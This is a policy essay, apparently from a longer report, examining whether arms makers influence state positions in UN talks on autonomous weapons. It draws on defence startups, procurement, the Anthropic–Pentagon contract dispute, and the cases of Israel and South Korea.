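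The two statements are compatible only if Scherf means a human always chooses the target. Tallis's argument would also cover a weapon that chooses its own targets within limits a commander has set, the kind of weapon the UN talks are about. Neither man asked for or opposed a treaty in these remarks.

American founders have been just as divided. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, Palmer Luckey of Anduril asked what moral high ground there was in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. A company spokesperson later said Luckey had not meant that robots should kill people on their own. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which makes software for flying military aircraft without a pilot, said the same year that neither Congress nor anyone else wanted fully autonomous weapons.

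The most specific objection to a rule comes from a trade press interview, Schindlbeck (2026), *We Must Not Tie Our Own Hands*. The interviewer mentions that the chief executive of Arx Robotics, a German maker of ground robots, had described how mandatory kill switches made drones vulnerable in Ukraine. Her interviewee, Patrick Glauner, agreed. He is a professor of AI who runs a consultancy and was about to give a keynote at a security trade fair. He opposed outright bans, argued that the Geneva Conventions were sufficient, and said that constant human approval would make a weapon useless once an enemy jammed its radio link.

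These are arguments against particular provisions in the UN drafts, such as the one that lets a system either be switched off by its users or neutralise itself. A manufacturer that dislikes radio-controlled kill switches would prefer self-neutralisation. But Glauner does not sell weapons and was giving an interview, not making a request to a ministry. Any link between the interview and a government's position in Geneva is an inference.

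### What a startup has at stake

A shipyard that sells frigates earns its money from hulls, engines, weapons and decades of maintenance. If a treaty required a sailor to approve each burst from the ship's automatic gun, the rule would affect one component and the yard would still sell the frigate. A tank maker is in a similar position.

In Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, Helsing's Scherf said European factories were already working two or three shifts and still struggled to make enough conventional weapons. He therefore wanted to simplify the hardware and put more of the weapon's ability into software. He calls the result "autonomous mass". The software makes the cheap drones worth buying, so a rule that restricts it takes away much of the reason to buy them.

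In July 2026 Helsing raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, much of it from American investors (Dina 2026, *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*). Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026) reported in February that the company plans to have its autonomous fighter aircraft, the CA-1, ready for operations in 2029. The UN experts are due to finish their text in 2028. Helsing's investors are therefore funding products that will reach the market just after governments decide what to restrict, and the prospect of a strict rule could lower the company's valuation well before any treaty took effect.

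Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, reports that Helsing sells only to democracies. This adds to the company's exposure to a treaty, because many of those countries, especially in Europe, would probably join, leaving it few other places to sell a banned weapon.

Other startups have attracted investment on the same expectation. Anduril raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion, and Shield AI raised $240 million in March 2025 at a valuation of $5.3 billion. But highly valued companies don't always have much at stake in this dispute. *Investoren pumpen 1,8 Milliarden US-Dollar in Helsing* (2026), a German aviation news report, links to headlines about a billion-scale funding round for Quantum Systems and a valuation close to that of the airline Lufthansa. Quantum Systems is best known for reconnaissance drones. A treaty on weapons that attack by themselves would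 not cover an unarmed drone unless it was part of a larger system that picked targets.

Helsing may also have less to lose from a treaty than its funding suggests. If no machine decides, as Scherf says, then a treaty requiring human approval would affect the company little and might hurt rivals who had built their weapons without it. Much depends on what the drone does when it loses contact with its operator. A treaty would probably allow software that keeps a drone on a target a soldier has already chosen, but ban or at least set conditions on software that finds a new one.

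### How a purchase creates a reason to resist

Procurement can give a government a stake in weapon autonomy before anyone in the foreign ministry has thought about it. Germany's purchase of loitering munitions shows most of the several steps in this process.

The armed forces first write a requirement, for example for a drone that can still hit a vehicle after jamming has cut the radio link. Such a requirement would rule out designs that need an operator until impact, without mentioning treaties. A company that persuades officials to include it has shaped what the state will later want to protect. No public document shows that Helsing or any other firm did this in Germany.

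The ministry then buys a small number to try. In spring 2025 it ordered loitering munitions for testing from two German startups, Helsing and Stark. Helsing's was the HX-2, a strike drone with onboard AI that the company advertises as resistant to jamming. By February 2026 the Bundeswehr planned to include the HX-2 in its first set of such drones and was waiting for the Bundestag's approval, osna.fm reported. Voting for the drone would give members of parliament a stake in it too.

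Next, a unit trains with the weapon. Soldiers learn to use it, officers rewrite their tactics around it, and commanders stop asking for whatever it replaced. The US Air Force is partway through this process with its programme for uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters. It chose Anduril and General Atomics in 2024 to build prototypes, both aircraft first flew in 2025, and an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working out how to fight with them. Shield AI supplies mission software for Anduril's aircraft. The Air Force says humans will decide when these jets use weapons.

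If a ban arrived at this point, the ministry would lose the price of the drones and have to retrain the unit, find a substitute and explain the waste to parliament. Its lawyers would also want to know what the ban covered. The UN expert group's definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a drone that could select its own targets might count as an autonomous weapon system even if German soldiers approved every strike. A defence ministry in that position would have good reason to ask its diplomats for a narrower definition, even if the manufacturer said nothing.

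This is the most plausible way for industry to influence governments, though in Germany's case it is still a prediction. Germany has signed calls for negotiations while buying these drones, so the purchase has not yet turned it against a treaty. The definition it argues for in 2027 will be a better test.

Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE, who spoke on the same panel as Tallis, called procurement one of the most overlooked sources of ethical problems. She said most armed forces buy AI systems that someone else has already trained, and their users often have little say in the specifications. IEEE has written a procurement standard, P3119, to help buyers question vendors' claims. A buyer who relies on the vendor to explain what a system can do may also rely on the vendor when diplomats ask whether a proposed rule is workable.

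### Companies that asked for limits

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, wrote to the CCW parties asking them to find a way to protect people from lethal autonomous weapons. In October 2022, six robotics companies led by Boston Dynamics promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but said they did not object to the technologies states already used to defend themselves.

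Few of the signatories sold weapons, so the limits cost them little, as the landmine ban cost most large companies little.

Employees have sometimes asked for stricter limits on military AI than their employers would. When Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, more than 3,000 of its staff signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology" (Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*). Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that commitment, which no law required it to keep.

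### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is a harder case because it had Pentagon business to lose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

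In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract to buy AI services. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

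Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable. Anthropic wanted a limit in its own contract until the technology was reliable enough, which falls well short of support for a ban.

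On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Within days the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk. Yet immediately afterwards the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, under different statutes, and the courts have disagreed:

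- In California, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. On 27 August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
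- In Washington, the federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation made under the other statute, and on 25 September it upheld that designation (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

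The two sides disagreed about who sets the limit on weapons, though officially not about the weapons themselves. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The American delegation showed a similar preference in Geneva, where it resisted putting some safeguards that resembled the Pentagon's own into an international text.

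The new clause also makes international law more important to the Pentagon, because once suppliers can no longer add their own restrictions, the law is the main outside limit on how the department may use their models. A government that has just removed its vendors' limits has an extra reason to oppose a treaty that would restore one. That reason comes from the government as a customer, and this supplier wanted to keep its limits.

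Other companies supported Anthropic, but mostly because of concerns about contracts. Four technology trade associations filed briefs supporting it. One of them, CCIA, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, although OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. No weapons maker filed a brief under its own name in March, when most of the outside groups filed theirs.

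### Why silence is hard to interpret

The documented requests concern orders, procurement rules, a cybersecurity law, contract terms and the export controls on which European trade associations have long lobbied. They do not include opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons or changing a definition in the UN text. The closest is the complaint about kill switches, which became public through an interview.

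Public evidence of firms' influence would probably be scarce even if that influence were great. National policymaking is confidential, as Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI noted in Transformer, and military requirements are often secret. Some contact also happens in settings that companies don't have to report as their own lobbying. Steeg, in *System of Systems*, an article for a German antimilitarist research group, reports that the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had invited at least 350 parliamentary staff on multi-day trips to arms industry sites. It is not known what anyone said about autonomy on those trips.

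Little evidence of lobbying may also mean that firms have hardly tried. Lobbying takes time and can embarrass a company, and a German or British firm has little reason to lobby over a treaty that Russia or the United States can block alone. Industry was similarly slow to engage with the Arms Trade Treaty.

The Anthropic case is useful because a lawsuit made private exchanges public, and they show a government dictating terms to a supplier. Hegseth's remark that no other vendor had raised such concerns is the best evidence that the rest accepted those terms, though he was trying to isolate Anthropic when he made it. But Anthropic sells a general-purpose model and does not depend on weapons for its income, so its emails are weak evidence of what a drone maker tells a ministry in private.

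If firms have stayed quiet because a treaty seemed remote, their requests for exemptions should start to appear in 2027, when the UN experts begin to settle definitions that could cover products already on sale. If firms instead influence governments through procurement, they may never need to make such requests, and defence ministries will ask for the exemptions themselves.

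## Israel

Israel abstained on the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, voted against it in 2025 and 2026, and opposed binding rules at the Review Conference in November 2026. It is one of the world's ten largest arms exporters and has fought in Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and Yemen since October 2023. The state owns two of the country's three largest arms makers, so these companies could influence its position without lobbying publicly.

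### Israel's reasons

Israeli diplomats have held much the same position for nine years. Yaron (2017), then Israel's deputy representative at the disarmament talks in Geneva, asked for a "careful and incremental" approach because the weapons were futuristic, and hoped delegates would avoid "apocalyptic scenarios". In a 2019 statement, *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, Maayan spoke of "weapons that do not yet exist" and listed their possible advantages, including more precise targeting and less danger to soldiers and civilians.

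Israel gave its fullest account in May 2024, in a submission printed by the United Nations. It argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons. That law consists of "primary rules", such as bans on particular weapons and rules on choosing targets. Israel said that human control, predictability and reliability may help an army apply these rules, but that no rule requires them. In Israel's view, a treaty that banned weapons for lacking them would therefore cause legal and practical problems.

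Israel added that judging a weapon's legality requires knowing where a commander means to use it and what people contribute to the process, as well as its capabilities. It also insisted that any definition keep the word "lethal".

The claim about human control fairly describes current law, but it isn't an argument against the new rule that some states want. The claim about capabilities is weaker. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers bans a weapon because of what it is designed to do, regardless of where it is used, and Israel has been a party to that protocol since 2000.

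Israel seems to object more to a binding outcome than to the talks themselves. According to UN transcripts, in September 2026 its delegate praised the expert group's report and told the preparatory meeting on two successive days that the report did not prejudge the nature of any instrument.

### The ministry that buys, sells and licenses

Israeli companies signed export contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, nearly 30 per cent more than in 2024, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The ministry's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) puts the 2015 total at $5.8 billion, so exports have a little more than tripled since then, although the ministry says they have quadrupled in a decade. Companies report these figures, which count contracts signed, not weapons delivered, so a few large orders can swing a year's total. Part of the 2025 record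 came from Germany's expanded order for Arrow 3, an interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles in space, according to the ministry's *Amid Record-Breaking Defense Exports* (2026).

Europe accounted for 36 per cent of the 2025 contracts, and Asia and the Pacific for 32 per cent.

The government owns all of Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Arrow missile defence system, drones and radars, and all of Rafael, which makes the Iron Dome air defence system. IAI's sales were about $6.1 billion in 2024. Elbit Systems, which is privately owned and listed in Tel Aviv and New York, had revenue of about $6.8 billion that year. Around two-thirds of its outstanding orders came from abroad, even though the Israeli army was buying heavily for its own war.

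Startups do much less business. By August 2026 Israel's defence ministry had ordered about $330 million of equipment from defence-tech companies and startups, twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to its *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026).

Every exporter also needs the ministry's permission. Traditionally a company has needed one licence to market a weapon to a foreign customer and another to export it. In 2025 the ministry's licensing agency processed 16,566 applications for marketing licences and 5,770 new applications for export licences, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Outlines Strategic Defense Export Priorities at DECA Annual Conference* (2025). A separate directorate promotes Israeli weapons abroad, so the same ministry buys for the army, helps companies to sell and decides what they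 may sell.

### The Harpy and the Harop

IAI's Harpy, a drone that attacks radar transmitters, almost certainly meets the definition the expert group adopted in September. Its crew chooses a type of target but not a specific radar, and the group's chair used that distinction to decide what the definition covers.

The Harop, its successor, is a less obvious case, because some customers may only ever use it with an operator picking the target. But it would probably count too, since it can also home in on a radar by itself and the definition depends on what a weapon can do rather than how an army uses it.

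Israel's arguments would protect both weapons from restrictions. IAI had been selling the Harpy for more than two decades when Maayan said that the weapons under discussion did not exist, so she can't have been counting it among them. She also said that human judgement would always be part of the process because the weapons would "operate as designed and programmed by humans". By that standard, the engineers who compile the Harpy's library of radar signals and the crew who set its search area supply the judgement before launch. Israel's insistence on considering context also helps, since using a Harpy over an isolated air defence battery is much easier to justify than using one over a city.

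None of this shows that IAI's sales shaped the arguments. The Israeli air force has its own interest in destroying enemy radars, and lawyers who knew nothing of the sales could have reasoned the same way.

The Harpy is also a small part of Israel's arms exports. All drones, including unarmed ones, made up 4 per cent of the 2025 contracts, or less than $800 million, although the ministry may count some loitering munitions as missiles. Missiles, rockets and air defences made up 29 per cent, or about $5.6 billion. Many air defences have automatic modes that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would cover, so Israel's exporters have far more at stake in air defences than in the Harpy. The Israeli army depends on the same air defences to stop incoming rockets.

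### Signs of an export interest

The best evidence that exports matter to Israeli policy comes from Amir Baram, the defence ministry's director general. In November 2025 he called exports "a central mechanism to strengthen the IDF", the Israel Defense Forces. In June 2026 he said that "our force buildup budget relies heavily on these partnerships", meaning that foreign customers help pay for the IDF's new weapons. A treaty that cut sales would therefore reduce the military's funding as well as the companies' revenue.

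Arms companies also have access to Israel's diplomats. The committee that drew up Israel's 2025 export reform included dozens of current and former officials from the defence ministry, the army, the arms companies and the foreign ministry, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025). The committee dealt with licensing, and the defence ministry's account of its work does not mention autonomous weapons, but it brought company representatives together with the foreign ministry, which represents Israel in Geneva.

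In *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv in 2018, the Israeli scholar Liran Antebi considered what the UN talks meant for Israel as "a manufacturer, exporter, and operator" of advanced military technology. She advised Israel to side with countries that took a similar approach, such as the United States and Russia, but did not say that exports had produced its existing policy.

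The diplomats do not mention sales. The closest they come is Maayan's remark that the talks should not hamper research, development and use of autonomous technology "for peaceful purposes". She presented this as a point all the parties had already agreed on, so it is weak evidence of a specifically Israeli concern.

Drone sales are a more direct test of the industry view, and they count against it. Drones made up about a quarter of the $12.5 billion in contracts signed in 2022, or roughly $3 billion (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports*, 2023). By 2025 that figure had fallen by about three-quarters, while Israel had gone from abstaining to voting against. Total exports and air defence contracts both rose over those years, so anyone who thinks sales hardened Israel's vote would have to argue that air defences were the reason.

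Israel's exports to Europe give some support to the industry view. Israel could protect its own army from a treaty by staying out. That would not protect sales to Europe, because European governments that joined would have to stop buying the banned weapons from anyone. An exporter therefore has more reason to block or narrow a treaty than a state worried only about its own forces. But Løvold describes Russia, not Israel, as the state that objected to the wording in the last hours of the November conference. In September the Israeli delegate had said only that Israel was ready to continue the discussion.

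### War, Washington and the UN

Israel was already wary of AI arms control in 2017 and 2019, when Yaron and Maayan spoke and its annual defence export contracts were worth less than half of what they are now. The fighting since 2023 therefore can't have created this position, though it may have made it firmer.

The army has its own reasons to resist new rules. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the organisation has documented Israel's military use of automated digital tools. Israeli journalists reported in 2024 that one such tool, Lavender, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Software like this is not a weapon, and the army says that its analysts check the targets. But the expert group's draft definition could cover targeting software if the army linked it closely enough to its drones. That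 would worry Israeli commanders even if nobody wanted to buy the software.

Israel's change from abstention to opposition fits its alliance with the United States better than it fits the war in Gaza. Israel abstained in 2023, less than four weeks after the war began, and did not vote against the 2024 resolution after a year of fighting. It moved to opposition only in 2025, when the United States did. But the 2025 resolution was the first to mention "future negotiation", which Israel had its own reasons to dislike, so the two states may have reacted separately to that phrase.

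An earlier dispute over the Harpy shows how much American support matters to Israel. In 2004 China sent back some of the Harpys it had bought in the 1990s for work that Washington regarded as an upgrade, and the Pentagon froze several joint projects with Israel. Israel gave way, putting its main ally ahead of a large customer for the Harpy, and in 2007 it passed a stricter law on arms exports.

Distrust of the UN may explain only part of Israel's position on autonomous weapons. Israel (2026) dismissed the work of a UN commission of inquiry into violations by Israelis and Palestinians, citing its "inherently flawed composition, mandate and methodology". Yet Israel calls the CCW the best forum for autonomous weapons and objects to initiatives outside the convention, where a majority could adopt a treaty over its opposition. Distrust may well explain why Israel doesn't want talks in New York.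 But Israel has a veto in Geneva, so distrust alone can't explain its opposition to a protocol negotiated there, unless Israeli officials fear that hostile bodies would later use the protocol to judge their army. That is plausible, but I know of no Israeli statement to that effect.

Israel is a partial test of the view that arms makers can accept rules. Companies tend to give up a weapon when it earns them little, they have a substitute, and the rule also binds their rivals. The Harpy meets the first two conditions, since it brings in little of the industry's income and the Harop is a possible substitute. The third condition fails because Iran, Russia and Turkey all make loitering munitions, and none of them is likely to join a strict treaty soon.

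### Earlier treaties

Israel's record on other agreements helps to distinguish a concern for sales from a concern for its army's freedom to fight.

| Agreement | Main restriction | Israel's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer of a weapon that few armies had | Joined in 2000 |
| Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines (1997) | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Has not joined, but stopped exporting mines in 1994 and later stopped making them |
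| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Has not joined |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Arms exports | Voted for it and signed in 2014, but has not ratified |
| Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas (2022) | How armies use bombs and shells in towns; not legally binding | Took part in the talks but has not endorsed it |

Landmines are the strongest sign that Israel does not put arms sales first. It gave up its mine exports but still refused the ban because it wanted to keep mines on its own borders. It also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty after 2020, when its last known manufacturer had stopped production and it had no sales to protect until the new American contract. Israel also signed a treaty on arms exports. Signing without ratifying commits a government to little, but one that put sales first would probably not have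 signed.

The declaration on explosive weapons did not threaten any product. Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was enough to protect civilians in cities, the same argument it makes about autonomous weapons. Israel evidently uses this argument when it is concerned about how its army may fight, so its use in the talks on autonomous weapons is not evidence of a commercial motive.

Mines and cluster munitions were minor businesses for Israel, however, whereas air defence exports bring in billions of dollars a year. Israel has never had to decide whether to accept a treaty affecting an export of that size.

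### What would separate industry from threat

On the public record, military need and the American alliance are enough to explain Israel's votes. Export income may have reinforced these reasons, but Baram's remark shows why its influence is hard to measure. If foreign sales pay for the army's weapons, an official would probably see no difference between defending exports and defending the country.

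The most useful document for judging industry's influence would be the foreign ministry's instructions to its delegation before the November 2025 vote, with the other ministries' comments. A request from the defence ministry's export directorate or from IAI would support the view that industry shapes Israel's position. Comments only from the army's lawyers and planners would count against it. A public directive on autonomy in weapons, which Antebi urged Israel to consider in 2018, would also help, because it would show which limits the army can accept. If Israel then opposed those same limits in Geneva, the army's needs would be a poor explanation for its position.

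The negotiations in 2027 and 2028 may provide a test sooner. A ban on use and a ban on transfer would affect Israel differently, especially for a weapon that foreign customers want but its own forces no longer need. If Israel fought hard to keep selling such a weapon, the threat view would not easily explain it. Israel might instead accept limits on transfer and resist only limits on use, as it did with mines. A change of government in Washington could be just as informative. If the United States went back to supporting the resolution and Israel went back to abstaining, while Israel's wars and exports continued as before, neither the wars nor the exports would explain its vote well.

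## South Korea

Like Israel, South Korea is one of the world's ten largest arms exporters and has a hostile neighbour, but it has taken a more moderate position at the UN. It voted for the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, while Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against it in 2025. With the Netherlands, South Korea also leads the UN's broader work on military AI, but it has not joined calls to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its arms sales have grown very quickly, so its case can be used to test whether a government's position hardens as its companies sell more abroad.

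### Norms without obligations

South Korea's main project in this field is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits where governments, companies and researchers discuss principles for using AI in war. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. Seoul hosted the second in September 2024, together with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. About 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed the summit's non-binding "Blueprint for Action". At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, including South Korea but not the United States or China.

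The project has done better at the UN, where the First Committee has adopted a Korean-Dutch resolution on military AI every year since 2024. The November 2025 version passed by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and provided for three days of informal discussion in Geneva in 2026. A third version, which adds a "structured dialogue", won 171 votes on 30 October 2026, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website.

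None of this requires a state to change a weapon. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate describes a gradual approach and says the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint". That openness helps explain the high vote. The 2025 resolution's co-sponsors included Austria and Brazil, which want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Poland and Turkey, which abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in the same session.

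Russia told the committee that the Korean-Dutch text promoted "an exclusively Western approach" and that it was unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States voted for the 2024 version but opposed the next one, saying it risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Mexico, which wants a treaty on weapons, voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs. Russia says one of these promotes the idea of "responsible use" and the other promotes the REAIM summits.

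In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI systems other than autonomous weapons, South Korea wrote that people must stay responsible for what these systems do, and that armed forces should keep appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force. It also called binding rules "premature" while states lack a shared understanding of responsible military AI. It warned that restrictive debates "may stifle innovation" and wanted industry to take part in the discussions, because private companies drive much of the progress in AI.

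Companies would welcome these arguments, and so would an army that is counting on AI. The wish to include industry is weak evidence of resistance to rules, since Russia, which opposes a treaty much more firmly than South Korea does, objected to giving business a role. South Korea did not mention arms exports in the submission or in the views on autonomous weapons that the United Nations published in 2024.

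### The two paragraphs about negotiations

In 2025 the First Committee voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the autonomous weapons resolution before voting on the whole. South Korea abstained on two of them, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. In one, the third operative paragraph, the Assembly calls on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In the other, the tenth introductory paragraph, it notes the Secretary-General's calls to start negotiating a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some systems and regulate others.

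No other paragraph of the resolution mentions negotiations. South Korea supported the paragraph on the risk of an arms race and the one praising the 2025 consultations in New York, a paragraph that only the United States opposed. South Korea's reservations were therefore about starting negotiations, and it largely accepted the resolution's description of the problem.

Japan, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted for the resolution and abstained on the same two paragraphs as South Korea. All four are American allies close to Russia or China, and none is a large arms exporter. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the other large exporters that supported the resolution, voted for both paragraphs. If export income explained the abstentions, more of the large exporters and fewer of the Baltic states would probably have abstained with South Korea.

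Two joint statements from 2025 show a similar split. In May, 21 states, including South Korea, praised the Geneva expert group's progress (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025). Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) declared 42 states ready to negotiate. Nine of the 21 signed it, including France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, all significant arms exporters. The other 12, including South Korea, Japan, Britain, Poland and the Baltic states, did not sign.

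All 21 are American allies, so the alliance alone cannot explain who signed in September. The level of danger each country faces explains it somewhat better, but not fully. Finland signed despite its long border with Russia, while Canada and Greece did not.

South Korea explained its reasons at the November 2025 meeting of CCW parties in its *Working paper* (2025). It asked the expert group to focus on its mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion" and said future discussions should stay within the CCW. For more detail, it pointed to a joint explanation that a group of states had given in the First Committee. This was probably the one Britain delivered, since it is the only group explanation that Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists for the autonomous weapons resolution.

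The October 2026 resolution was harder for South Korea to support because it called for negotiations outright. South Korea did not vote against it, but may have been one of the nine states that abstained. At the Review Conference a month later, South Korea had little need to voice its reservations, since Russia was already objecting to the word "negotiate".

### From the sentry gun to the uncrewed howitzer

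South Korea's best-known autonomous weapon is the SGR-A1, a gun designed to guard the demilitarised zone, the four-kilometre-wide strip between the two Koreas. Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, developed it with researchers at Korea University and presented it in 2006. Its cameras detect people approaching by day or night. The gun can then ask for a password through a loudspeaker and either sound an alarm or shoot. The company said a human operator would decide whether to shoot, but the gun also had an automatic mode. The army tested it in the zone in 2010.

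The SGR-A1's automatic mode is enough to bring it within the expert group's definition. The gun would also fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since its intended targets are people walking south. It would have a better chance of being permitted under the expert group's December 2025 draft, because it stays in one place, covers a strip closed to civilians and has an operator who can switch it off.

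Even in that strip, an automatic gun could kill people who are not attacking. In June 2024, North Korean soldiers carrying work tools crossed the line several times, apparently by accident, and went back after South Korean troops fired warning shots. Other North Korean soldiers have crossed to defect. The gun would have to distinguish these people from attackers within seconds.

Customers may care about human control over weapons as much as diplomats do. DoDAAM, a South Korean company, sold a gun turret called the Super aEgis II to buyers in the Gulf. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the first version could fire by itself, but every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. The company then required an operator to enter a password and approve the shot. A treaty requiring human approval would have changed little for DoDAAM, since its customers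 already wanted such safeguards.

The weapons that made South Korea a large exporter have little to do with autonomy. In 2022 Poland placed first orders worth about $12 billion for tanks, howitzers and light combat aircraft, which human crews operate and aim. Air defence exports are more relevant because missile interceptors like the Cheongung-II usually have automatic modes. Between 2022 and 2024, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq agreed to buy Cheongung-II interceptors for roughly $9 billion in total.

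Newer South Korean weapons are closer to the kind that proposed rules on autonomous weapons would cover. Hanwha Aerospace, the country's largest arms maker, sells the K9 howitzer, which normally has a crew of five. A new version with an automatic loader needs three, and the company plans one with nobody on board. The uncrewed version would not be an autonomous weapon system if a person still chose its targets. At a Seoul arms fair in October 2025, Hanwha also showed a loitering munition for its Chunmoo rocket launcher. The munition would use AI to find targets after launch, and if it attacked without an operator's approval, most of the proposed rules would apply to it.

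### An agency that buys and sells

South Korea's share of the world's major arms exports more than doubled in the decade to 2020–24. In 2022 President Yoon Suk Yeol set a target for the country to become the world's fourth-largest arms exporter by 2027, and his successor from a rival party, Lee Jae Myung, has kept the aim of joining the top four.

The Defense Acquisition Program Administration, part of the defence ministry, buys weapons for the armed forces, manages their development, licenses exports and helps companies win foreign orders. Its officials therefore have two reasons to dislike a rule that would prohibit a new munition, because the armed forces would lose the weapon and the manufacturer would lose the customers who help pay for it. The foreign ministry has represented South Korea publicly on the REAIM resolution, and the public record does not show how much weight the ministry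 gives the agency's views.

Companies also have access to the officials who write AI policy. In 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the president, visited Hanwha. Such a visit can lead officials to see military AI as a growth industry, but it is not evidence that Hanwha raised the UN talks.

In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers abroad announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because it had opened a research centre on military AI with the defence company Hanwha Systems. They ended the boycott within days, after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Neither Hanwha Systems nor the South Korean government had to accept a rule on such weapons.

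In the second episode, Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020. Norway's state pension fund had excluded Hanwha from its investments over these weapons, and European governments that had banned them were becoming important customers for its other products. Exports thus gave the company a reason to distance itself from the weapons, while South Korea stayed outside the ban and kept its freedom to use them against North Korea. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the industry view, and it fits the view that a large company can give up a minor product to protect its main business.

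### North Korea, conscripts and Washington

North Korea has well over a million troops. South Korea had about 450,000 in July 2025, according to its defence ministry, a fifth fewer than six years earlier, mainly because there are fewer young men to conscript. Uncrewed howitzers and guns that can monitor a fence continuously are an obvious way to make up for the shortage. South Korea has also stayed out of the treaty banning landmines, which serve a similar purpose along the same border.

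The North is working on such weapons too. In 2025 Kim Jong Un inspected tests of attack drones that state media said used AI, and his soldiers have gained experience of drone warfare by fighting for Russia against Ukraine. North Korea voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025 and 2026. A South Korean planner could reasonably doubt that it would join or obey a treaty.

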